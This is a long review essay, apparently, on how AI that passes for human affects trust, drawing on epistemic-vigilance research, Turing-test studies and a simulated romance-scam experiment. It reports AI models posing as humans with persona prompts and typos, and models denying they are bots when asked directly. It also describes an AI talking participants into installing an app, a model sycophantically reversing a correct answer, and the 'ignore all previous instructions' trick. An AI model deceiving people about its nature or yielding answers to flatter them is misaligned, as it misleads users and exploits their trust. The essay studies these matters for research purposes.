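# How AI that passes for human affects whom people trust

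## The question and the theory of epistemic vigilance

AI systems can now hold written conversations that many people cannot tell from conversations with another person. People come across them on forums, in customer chats and in comment threads, often without being told that a machine is writing. An undisclosed AI is one whose conversation partner has not been told this. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how listeners decide whom to believe, but most of that work assumed the speaker was human. Once listeners can no longer assume this, their trust may rise in some cases and fall in others.

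Suppose a tenant writes on a housing forum that the landlord is keeping a deposit to pay for repainting. Two minutes later, an account called dan_h replies that landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear and must return the money within thirty days. Dan_h also says that he had the same problem last year and got a full refund. The tenant cannot tell from the text whether dan_h is a former tenant or an AI that a company runs to find customers for its deposit-claims service.

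Over many such exchanges, the tenant's trust can become discriminating, meaning higher for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. It can also stay high for everyone (blanket trust) or sink for everyone (blanket distrust). Blanket trust and blanket distrust are both indiscriminate, because the tenant treats good and bad advisers the same.

Discriminating trust also differs slightly from calibrated trust, which matches how often sources are right. Suppose two kinds of account are equally common, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. A reader who believes the first kind 90% of the time and the second 50% is calibrated. A reader who believes them 70% and 30% of the time separates them just as sharply, but is too suspicious of both. A third reader who believes both kinds 70% of the time does not discriminate at all, yet has the same average trust as the calibrated reader. Which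 outcome has occurred therefore cannot be determined from average trust alone.

### Vigilance as a support for trust

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people check what others tell them, and the people who tell them, for reasons to doubt. The term comes from a group of cognitive scientists and philosophers around Dan Sperber. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that other people are wrong no more often than we are, and know things that we do not. If honest mistakes were the only danger, relying on others even blindly might be worthwhile. The greater danger is that speakers and listeners have different interests. A listener wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and a false statement sometimes does that better than a true one.

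If listeners had no way to sort good information from bad, the losses from deception could cancel the gains from listening. Since communication is so common, Sperber and colleagues infer that people must calibrate their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average. This inference does not show how good anyone's calibration is, and the group describes several of its assumptions as rather speculative.

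The checks are of two kinds. Some concern whether the source is both competent and benevolent. Neither quality is fixed. A friend who knows Japanese prints well may give poor advice about them when she has one to sell. Matching trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces they saw for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings others made with no time limit.

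Other checks concern the content. Understanding a sentence already brings to mind some of what the listener believes about its subject, so noticing a conflict with those beliefs takes little extra effort. How the listener resolves the conflict depends on the source. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the claim. If a man who looks about twenty says he is 29, the listener revises their first guess, because the man ought to know his own age. A listener who is confident of both the source and the old belief has to either trust the source less or revise the belief.

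Both kinds of check apply to dan_h's reply. The tenant can check the thirty-day deadline on a government website, but has only dan_h's word for the story about last year's refund.

Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is compatible with trust and describe it as "the opposite of blind trust". They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People pass without hesitation within inches of strangers who could knock them over, while tracking the paths of those around them and looking out for absent-minded or aggressive walkers. This monitoring is mostly unconscious and increases when the situation calls for it. The walkers can trust each other because they are all watching.

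According to the theory, vigilance has weak spots. People may well notice in a face-to-face conversation that two witnesses are repeating the same rumour, but they tend to miss this across a whole population. A belief can then spread because everyone who passes it on takes everyone else's acceptance as evidence. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance at this scale short-sighted. Five forum accounts that agree with dan_h would be an example if a single operator ran all six.

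### Belief by default

A rival account holds that people believe first and doubt only when something makes them. Its best-known experiments come from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who revived a dispute between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that a person could understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already meant accepting it, and that rejecting it was a second step. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two kinds of mind to libraries. Descartes' librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so a book without a tag is simply unread. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work but means that a new novel passes for fact until someone has read it. Both librarians sort the books identically if they can finish, but interrupting them reveals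 which system they use.

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they were learning Hopi vocabulary, though the words were nonsense. A screen showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and on most trials the word "true" or "false" appeared a few seconds later. Sometimes the students were interrupted by a tone just after that word and had to press a button as fast as possible. In a later test, the interruption made little difference to true sentences, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false sentences, the figure fell from 55% to 35%. Interruption thus led students to mistake false sentences for true ones but not the reverse, as Spinoza's model predicts. The estimate is rough because each student saw only two interrupted false sentences.

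Sperber and colleagues object that the statements in the experiment didn't matter to the participants. A student in Texas had no reason to spend effort rejecting the claim that a twyrin is a doctor, because nothing followed for the student from its being false. They point to later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the statements were ones whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". They also argue that if people examine a message only when circumstances call for it, they must already be monitoring the circumstances.

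The objection about relevance has less force against a second set of experiments, in which the false information plainly bore on the decision participants had to make. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), participants read crime reports that included statements marked as false, then recommended prison sentences. Those who also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5 still acted on the false statements. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on rationality, they recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when the statements made it worse. Participants with no second task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

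*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) later challenged the mechanism itself by repeating the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, participants mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false. The pattern reversed for implausible statements, which looks more like people checking content than believing it automatically.

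Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested the tagging idea. Their 208 participants read advertising claims for invented brands. Most claims carried a badge marking them as true or false, which participants later had to recall. A statistical model separated real memory from guessing, which Gilbert's analysis had not done in this way. If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should remember "false" badges better than "true" ones. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge was 0.66 for "false" and 0.62 for "true". In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 0.57 for "false" and 0.61 for "true". Neither difference was statistically significant. Spinoza's model still has defenders among philosophers. *Belief*, a recent paper in its favour, stresses that people go on to reason from information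 they took in while distracted. But the model now looks somewhat doubtful as an account of how memory stores truth and falsity.

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed partly from Gilbert's ideas, concerns behaviour and does not need that account of memory. As Levine explains in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people tend to believe what others tell them, and it does not even occur to them that perhaps they should not. Levine first saw this as lazy thinking but later as useful, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could hardly work otherwise.

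Listeners believe what they are told by default, and only a trigger, such as a known motive to lie or a warning from a third party, leads them to question it. According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deceptive communication in autism, a strong enough trigger makes listeners suspicious, and they begin to scrutinise the message. They judge it to be deceptive if the evidence of deception crosses a threshold, and otherwise go back to believing it.

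Suspicion does not make people much better at detecting lies. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that participants in hundreds of laboratory studies correctly sorted truths from lies 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) adds that suspicious people catch more lies but also wrongly doubt more truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel out. In signal detection terms, suspicion shifts response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject statements, and leaves sensitivity, the ability to tell truths from lies, about the same.

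In *An Idle and Most False Imposition* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Shieber uses this record to argue that people are too bad at detecting deception, honesty and competence for the theory of epistemic vigilance to be true. He argues that they attend to a speaker's social status instead. The evidence is strong for judgements based on a speaker's manner. Sperber and colleagues accept that nonverbal signs of lying are hard to read, but they think vigilance works through judgements about topic, motive and situation. Levine, too, holds that people do much better outside the laboratory, where they can check facts, consider motives and draw on what they already know. The 54% is therefore weak evidence about vigilance of that kind. But the tenant knows nothing of dan_h's motives and has mostly dan_h's manner to go on. If Shieber is right, an account that writes like a lawyer will win trust whether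 a person or an AI runs it.

The closest parallel to an undisclosed AI in the older research is the confederate, a research assistant who poses as an ordinary participant. According to Levine, real participants almost never suspect confederates, with a detection rate near zero instead of 54%. He is speaking from experience, not reporting a measured result. A defender of vigilance could also reply that participants lose nothing by being wrong about who is sitting next to them. Still, his remark shows how easily people can fail to question who a speaker is.

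The "Adaptive-Lie-Detector" theory, which Stel and van Dijk (2021) describe in *Response*, offers a third explanation for the same tendency to believe. It holds that people use reliable cues when they have them. Without such cues, they make an educated guess that a message is honest, because most communication is. On this view, people base their trust on how honest communication around them usually is, so their trust should change when that does.

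### Mercier and the cost of rejecting good information

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's coauthors, has since presented vigilance more optimistically under the name "open vigilance". In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he describes this as a rebranding of the same concept. The word "open" reflects his view that people check messages so that they can safely accept more of them.

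Mercier argues that if our ancestors resembled chimpanzees, humans evolved from suspicion towards openness. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to where something is, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. He therefore rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly learned to doubt. The openness depended on signals that were worth believing, which can exist even between predator and prey, whose interests are opposed. In Mercier's example, a gazelle jumps on the spot in front of a pack of wild dogs, which shows that it is fit and would probably outrun them. The dogs can rely on this signal because a sick or injured gazelle cannot jump like that.

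The example also suggests what changes when machines write like people. A patient, detailed reply with a personal story used to require time and perhaps some experience, so it was some evidence, though weak, of the writer's good will. An AI can produce the same reply with almost no effort.

Mercier thinks people today more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, he says the main effect of living in an environment our brains did not evolve for is "that we don’t accept enough new information". He notes that nearly everyone who believes a COVID vaccine will kill them has also encountered correct information. In the Wiblin interview, he adds that dozens of experiments, if not hundreds, show that people's views move in the right direction when they get a good argument or hear from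 an authority they trust, though often not far enough. If he is right, a fall in trust is not a safe outcome, because it would add to the kind of error people already make most.

### What the accounts predict for an unknown speaker

None of these theories had undisclosed AI in view when it began, but each has consequences for the tenant.

On the vigilance account, the tenant has almost no information for checking the source but can still check the content as usual. An unknown source, unlike a trusted one, usually can't overturn a weakly held belief. The tenant should therefore accept what fits with existing knowledge, look up the deadline, and give the refund story little weight. Because this response separates claims much better than it separates speakers, the tenant will often disregard surprising but correct advice from a real former tenant. If bad advice became common enough on the forum,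 the argument about the survival of communication implies that people would stop reading it altogether.

Truth-default theory predicts blanket trust as long as the question does not arise, because people do not consider whether what they read is true unless something triggers them to. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and opens with students who used references that an AI had made up. A news story about bots or another user's accusation could be a trigger. Given what Levine reports about suspicion, the tenant would then move towards blanket distrust, doubting good and bad advisers alike. The tenant could avoid this by checking the content against facts, which Levine regards as the best test.

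Gilbert's model predicts that a tenant who reads dan_h's advice in a hurry and later learns that it was false may go on believing it, because rejecting a belief takes attention. According to the educated-guess theory, trust depends on what people think the forum is like. If they come to believe that half the accounts are machines working for someone else, their trust in every account they cannot identify should fall, including those of real tenants.

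The predictions differ most when people begin to suspect that some speakers may be AI. To test them, an experiment has to measure trust in reliable and unreliable speakers separately, before and after participants learn of this possibility.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces the main passages. Dennett wanted the law to forbid both making counterfeit people and passing them along, as it does with counterfeit money. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist and notes that it is scathing about an AI community that includes many of Dennett's admirers.

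The blog Philosophical Disquisitions spells out a simple argument suggested by the comparison with money: forgery deserves severe punishment because it undermines social trust, and counterfeit people resemble forged notes in the relevant respects, so making them deserves severe punishment too. The blog finds that this does not do Dennett justice, and his passages on trust do go further. Dennett writes that even if people learn reliable ways to expose counterfeits, the damage to human trust will be enormous. He does not explain this step in detail, but it is easy to follow in the case of money, where shopkeepers start checking genuine notes too once forged ones circulate.

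Dennett thinks that from there, counterfeit people may talk us into policies and convictions that leave us open to still more manipulation, or we may turn off our attention and become passive. The first outcome is blanket trust that someone exploits, and the second is close to blanket distrust. Dennett does not include discriminating trust as a possible outcome and offers no measurements, so the strength of his argument depends on whether people really lack that third option.

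Some readers at Daily Nous thought that Dennett's own philosophy conflicted with his argument. He had argued for decades that we may treat a system as having beliefs and aims whenever doing so helps us predict it, and it often helps with a chatbot. Others answered that having beliefs in this sense is not the same as being a person. This distinction is what matters for the tenant, because it may be useful to think of dan_h as wanting to help but still a mistake to suppose that dan_h ever had a deposit to lose.

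Wiblin asked Mercier whether convincing junk could become so easy to produce that people mistrust everything a little more and give up on forming views, which is close to Dennett's second ending. Mercier doubts it. He says people judge most plausible news by who passes it on, and a reliable newspaper or a knowledgeable colleague stays reliable however much junk there is elsewhere. He thinks the worry would be justified if the people who select and relay information could no longer do their job, or if there was little trust to begin with, which is why authoritarian governments can gain by spreading confusion. Mercier's answer works best for news passed on by a source people know. It applies less to the tenant, because nobody the tenant knows has vouched for dan_h.

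## How well people can tell an AI from a person

In short text chats, people recognise a well-prompted AI about as often as they would by guessing, and sometimes less often. They do better when they hear it speak. Most of the evidence comes from people who, unlike the tenant reading dan_h's reply, had been warned that they might be dealing with a machine.

### The three-party Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to pass for the human, and the judge has to decide which one is the person. If judges pick the machine half the time, they are doing no better than guessing.

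Some researchers have used a simpler version of the Turing test, in which the judge talks to only one witness. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges talked to one witness for five minutes and took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. That figure depends partly on response bias, because judges who call nearly every witness human raise it. In the two-witness version, the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and can compare them directly, so this bias doesn't affect the result.

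Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this harder version with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. Judges saw both chats side by side and sent the first message in each. The AI replied after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages. After at most five minutes, judges said which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median chat was only eight messages long.

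The systems included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, each tested with and without instructions to play a character, or persona. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows the share of games in which judges picked the AI as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
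| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The low figure for ELIZA shows that the judges were not simply guessing. Some of those it fooled had also reasoned about their choice. One took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

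Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If they had noticed no difference between the machine and the people, the figure would have been near 50%, so they did notice a difference but misinterpreted it. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each witness with a mental picture of how people talk and how AI talks, and a machine can match the picture of a person better than a real person does. GPT-4.5 had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and they add that the human witnesses might have done equally well with the same instruction.

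Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted success among both students and Prolific workers. Students did better than Prolific workers, perhaps because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two thirds of games.

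### What the persona contributed

Even without a persona, the models' prompt included instructions to convince the judge that they were human, the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it because it had done best of five prompts in an earlier trial. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona but won most of them with it.

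Both cases used the same model, so it could already write like a person, but it was poor at choosing which person to imitate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may have "not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". This evidence suggests that a company that wanted dan_h to pass for a former tenant would have needed someone to write a good description of one.

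A test in Finland suggests that writing a convincing prompt is no longer much of an obstacle. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to a language model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The suggested prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. It also included instructions to avoid lists, textbook structure and constant friendly validation, habits that give chatbots away. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model because judges could not use length as a clue.

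In each round, a judge wrote a question, saw an answer from ChatGPT 5.2 next to one from another participant, and chose between them. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen had expected their judges to do well, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct (47%) and 16 were wrong. In the other three, judges rated their own choice as uncertain. With so few games, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, but even the top of that range rules out the idea that Finnish speakers can easily spot the machine in their own language.

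### Whether more time helps

People may exchange messages online for days, so Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 205 Prolific workers and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa-3.1 had reached 65% among Prolific workers in the five-minute version, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but they still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1.

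In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out that Turing never set a time limit for the game and suggest that limits may explain why machines have passed. They put judges and witnesses in separate rooms at a New Zealand university and let each judge take as long as they liked, which averaged about 14 minutes. The judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. For comparison, the researchers also ran the party game that Turing started from, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges were right in only 16 of those 37 games, so the men passed as women far more often than the machine passed as human.

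This is the clearest recent case of people telling an AI from a person, but the time they had is probably not the reason. People were no more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones, although with only one error in the computer game, an effect of time would be hard to detect. The games in Finland also had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, yet the judges there did no better than chance.

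The model and its instructions are a likelier explanation. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and told it to answer in formal language, use at most two sentences, and seldom ask a question back. The prompt also asked for frequent grammatical errors, but formal sentences with mistakes are a poor imitation of a student chatting, and judges in other studies often decide by style. The result therefore shows that people can detect an AI with unsuitable instructions, even one that can write well, but it provides little evidence about how well they would detect one set up more carefully.

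The newest model in any of these tests is ChatGPT 5.2. Stronger models now exist, so the figures probably understate how well a current system could pass for human.

### Speech and other media

People can tell an AI from a person more easily by listening than by reading. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking with nine speech-to-speech AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether the second speaker was human. They mistook the AI for a person 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

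The systems were recognizable by how they spoke. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Raters scored them close to people on logic and on remembering what had been said. Familiarity with AI helped people identify the systems in speech, though it had not in text. The most experienced listeners were right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%.

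Listeners in the test only overheard a conversation and could not ask anything, which made their task harder than it would be on a phone call. But the systems date from 2025, and developers may since have fixed some of these faults, so newer systems may be harder to detect. Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech programs read scripts aloud, and these recordings fooled listeners more often than most of the nine conversational systems did. A scammer who needs only a convincing voice to read prepared lines therefore has an easier job than one who needs an AI to hold a spoken conversation.

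Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that estimated how accurately people tell AI from human work. All three estimates for voice were clearly above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. The count for text is low partly because Ramos treats the number of judges as the sample size, so a study with few judges can hardly ever count as clearly above chance, even when the judges do very well. In one such study, two people who rate applications to a physiotherapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

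Some people may be far better than average at telling AI writing from human writing, but knowing the subject is not enough to make someone good at it. In other studies in the review, experienced surgeons were right 54% of the time about whether a person or an AI had written a manuscript in their field, and members of a medical school's admissions committee were right 56% of the time about personal statements.

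A warning can matter more than expertise. One of the two text results above chance came from a small study of women who chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. This fits truth-default theory, but a warning isn't enough by itself, since every judge in the three-party tests had one.

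### Why the usual cues fail

Older experiments with models of the GPT-3 generation showed that a lack of differences between AI and human text did not fully explain why people couldn't tell them apart. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to read short self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. In the three main experiments, readers identified the source correctly between 50% and 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers did not help, nor did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

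Yet the readers agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If people agree about which texts are human but are right only half the time, they must share cues that don't work.

Jakesch and colleagues compared the features readers used to tell AI text from human text with the features that actually differed. Readers tended to see first-person pronouns and mentions of family as human, although both were about equally common in human and AI texts. They took long words, unusual word pairs and grammatical mistakes as signs of AI, although all three were more common in human texts. They also associated repetitive or nonsensical text with AI, and both features were in fact more common in AI texts. A rule that used only these last two cues would have been more accurate than the readers were, at 58.8%.

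When many people rely on the same flawed cues, those cues are also easy to exploit. The researchers trained programs to predict which texts readers would think were human, then used the predictions to select AI texts, without improving the language model that wrote them. New readers judged the selected texts to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts that people had written.

People have since come to interpret some of the cues the opposite way. In 2023, readers were slightly inclined to see grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI. In later tests, judges cited typos as a sign of a person, presumably because they had learned that chatbots normally write cleanly. But someone writing a persona prompt can tell the chatbot to make typos.

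The Finnish judges made the same mistake. One asked both witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The first answered in colloquial Finnish that one should not stress about what others think. The second recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first as human because of a missing comma and a slangy verb, without considering which answer was more specific. Judges took colloquial language as a sign of a person in 23 rounds of the experiment, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

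Segersven and Henttonen find this striking because language had been the most reliable cue in earlier games of this type, in which people from one social group tried to pass as members of another. The judges were applying a test that works on human impostors, who give themselves away by using the local style awkwardly, whereas imitating a style is what a language model does best.

Judges in Finland did better when they looked for signs of a personal history or tested known weaknesses of language models. Those in San Diego did best when they typed nonsense or tried a stock trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may just have been more skilled. Judges made small talk in 61% of games. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, since models have learned from a vast amount of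 writing about them. Witnesses who didn't know something that any AI should know were usually human, but a model can also feign ignorance.

The tenant could try these tricks on dan_h, but few people send gibberish to a stranger who is giving them free legal advice.

### The Cognitive Trojan Horse hypothesis

Besides judging who is speaking, people use cues to decide whether to believe the speaker. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Andrew Maynard (2026) of Arizona State University builds on Sperber's account of vigilance to propose that AI may get past it without any deception. Patient help from a stranger was a sign of good will because it took time, and a fluent explanation was a sign of competence because it usually took thought. A language model produces both almost effortlessly, whether or not what it writes is true.

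Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals", because the AI really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities don't indicate what they would in a person. People have long coped with signals that are easy to produce, such as advertising slogans, but they know that slogans are easy to produce and that the advertiser wants their money. An AI's answer looks as though it took effort, responds to the reader's own situation and has no obvious motive. Readers may accept it by default because nothing prompts them to doubt it.

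In the commentary *Honest Non-Signals*, Mishra (2026) describes showing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, two circles of different sizes, drawn to resemble a well-known illusion in which the circles are equal. Claude correctly said that one was bigger, then apologised and reversed its answer when Mishra expressed doubt. Such deference from a person would suggest second thoughts, but from Claude it may reflect only that apologies tend to follow challenges in the text it learned from.

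Maynard says that nobody has yet tested this hypothesis directly. He cites research in which fluent statements seemed truer to people even when they knew better, and warnings did not remove the effect. He also cites a study with nearly 77,000 participants in which AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. He concedes that the study measured short-term changes on particular topics, not a failure of vigilance. The AI messages may have persuaded people for an ordinary reason, such as better arguments.

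The Turing tests, however, offer some evidence that people can learn to discount fluency, as they learned to discount advertising, at least while they are wondering whether they are talking to a machine. Judges who are looking for a machine distrust polish and pick as human the witnesses who make mistakes, use slang or lack knowledge. Maynard allows for this, since he thinks much of vigilance is learned and expects a weaker effect when users have been warned or are comparing sources.

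He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to catch its errors. The tests give this idea little support. Familiarity with AI made listeners better at recognising synthetic speech but made no consistent difference in tests using text. These results do not refute the idea, though, because people who recognise an AI may still be influenced by it.

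Maynard wrote about openly artificial assistants and left covert manipulation aside, but the argument needs fewer assumptions when applied to dan_h. A user of an assistant can remember that its patience takes no effort, whereas the tenant thinks a person took the time to reply and so has good reason to give that patience its usual weight.

### A week with an undisclosed AI

One experiment did put people in the tenant's position, with no warning and much more contact. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend people online for weeks and then talk them into fake investments. They told 22 participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least fifteen minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained member of university staff. The other was an AI, built mainly on Claude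 3.7 Sonnet, that played either a freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from real scammers' playbooks, but the chats remained platonic.

The researchers put considerable work into making the AI seem human. Programs split its long replies into short messages, added small typos and waited a few minutes before answering. The AI went offline at night, kept summaries of earlier days, and wrote first after a long silence unless the participant had said goodbye.

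On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. Participants also gave the AI higher scores for trust and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. The comparison is imperfect because the human partners were doing this as part of their jobs, had only six hours of training, and recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app. With 22 participants, the gap in compliance is also only about six people. The experiment gives good evidence that an AI can pass for human for a week, but weaker evidence that it earns more trust than a motivated person would.

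Several participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One became suspicious because the partner's answers were so nice and caring, and asked whether he was using AI to write them. "Once he said he's typing in between his work projects I believed him", recalled the participant, who came to picture a lonely programmer who missed his parents and his favourite food. At other times, the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted its apology for being so forgetful that day.

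These accounts bear on Maynard's hypothesis in two ways. First, the partner's knowledge and warmth aroused participants' suspicion rather than simply lowering their vigilance. Second, that suspicion ended as soon as the partner offered an explanation that would have been reasonable from a person, because participants judged it by what they knew of busy or absent-minded people. Truth-default theory also describes this return to belief after suspicion.

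People also can't rely on asking outright whether they are talking to an AI. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial models playing a human persona, asking each model five questions twenty times each. The questions ranged from "Are you a bot?" to an appeal to ethics, and none of the answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

At the end of the week, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, in which people reinterpret oddities they had previously explained away. Hindsight can explain why the answer then seemed obvious, but participants without any evidence would have been wrong about half the time, so the chats must have contained usable evidence. During the week, participants could overlook a forgotten name if a new friend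 might believably forget it. Once they knew that one partner was an AI, they could ask which of the two was more likely to have made that mistake.

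## What a rational listener should do when speakers cannot be told apart

A listener who cannot tell people from AI can still work out how far to trust a stranger if they have a fair idea of how common AI is and how often each kind of speaker is right. Suppose that on the tenant's forum, 80% of the accounts belong to people, whose claims are true 90% of the time. The other 20% belong to AIs, whose claims are true 40% of the time. All accounts post equally often. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and 40% may be far too low for a current model.

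Trust here means the probability the tenant assigns to a claim being true. Of every 100 claims, 80 come from people, who get 72 right, and 20 come from AIs, which get 8 right. So 80 of the 100 are true, and if nothing in a post shows who wrote it, the tenant should trust every account at 0.80. That is below the people's accuracy of 0.90 and twice the AIs' accuracy of 0.40, but no other single figure would do better.

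### Calibrated but not discriminating

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. The tenant's hundred predictions of 0.80 are calibrated because they add up to 80, and 80 of the claims are true. The tenant therefore knows how many claims to expect to be true, but not which ones. A tenant who didn't know there were AIs on the forum could arrive at the same figure by checking a few hundred past claims and finding that four fifths held up.

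The Brier score can measure how much accuracy the tenant loses by not being able to tell people from AIs. It is the average squared difference between the trust given to each claim and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. If the tenant gives every claim a trust of 0.80, each true claim adds 0.04 and each false one adds 0.64. With 80% of claims true, the average is 0.16. A tenant who knew every source, and gave people 0.90 and AIs 0.40, would score 0.12. A tenant who decided that nobody can know anything online, and gave every claim 0.5, would score 0.25.

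Murphy showed in 1973 that this score has three parts, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) recounts. One is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which is 0.16 for everyone on this forum. The other two are miscalibration, which raises the score, and discrimination, which lowers it.

| Listener | Trust in people | Trust in AIs | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
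|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the source | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Cannot tell, trusts at the average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Knows the source, too suspicious | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gives everyone 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two listeners who score 0.16 need different remedies. The suspicious one only has to trust both kinds of speaker more. The one who trusts at the average rate is calibrated, so becoming more trusting or more careful would make the score worse. Only information about the sources could improve it. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that giving every case the average rate is the only way to be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between cases at all.

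Lee and See used "resolution" to mean how much trust in a machine changes with its capabilities, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains. The tenant who gives everyone 0.80 shows no resolution, because dan_h would get the same trust whether he was right nine times in ten or four times in ten.

### How the stakes decide

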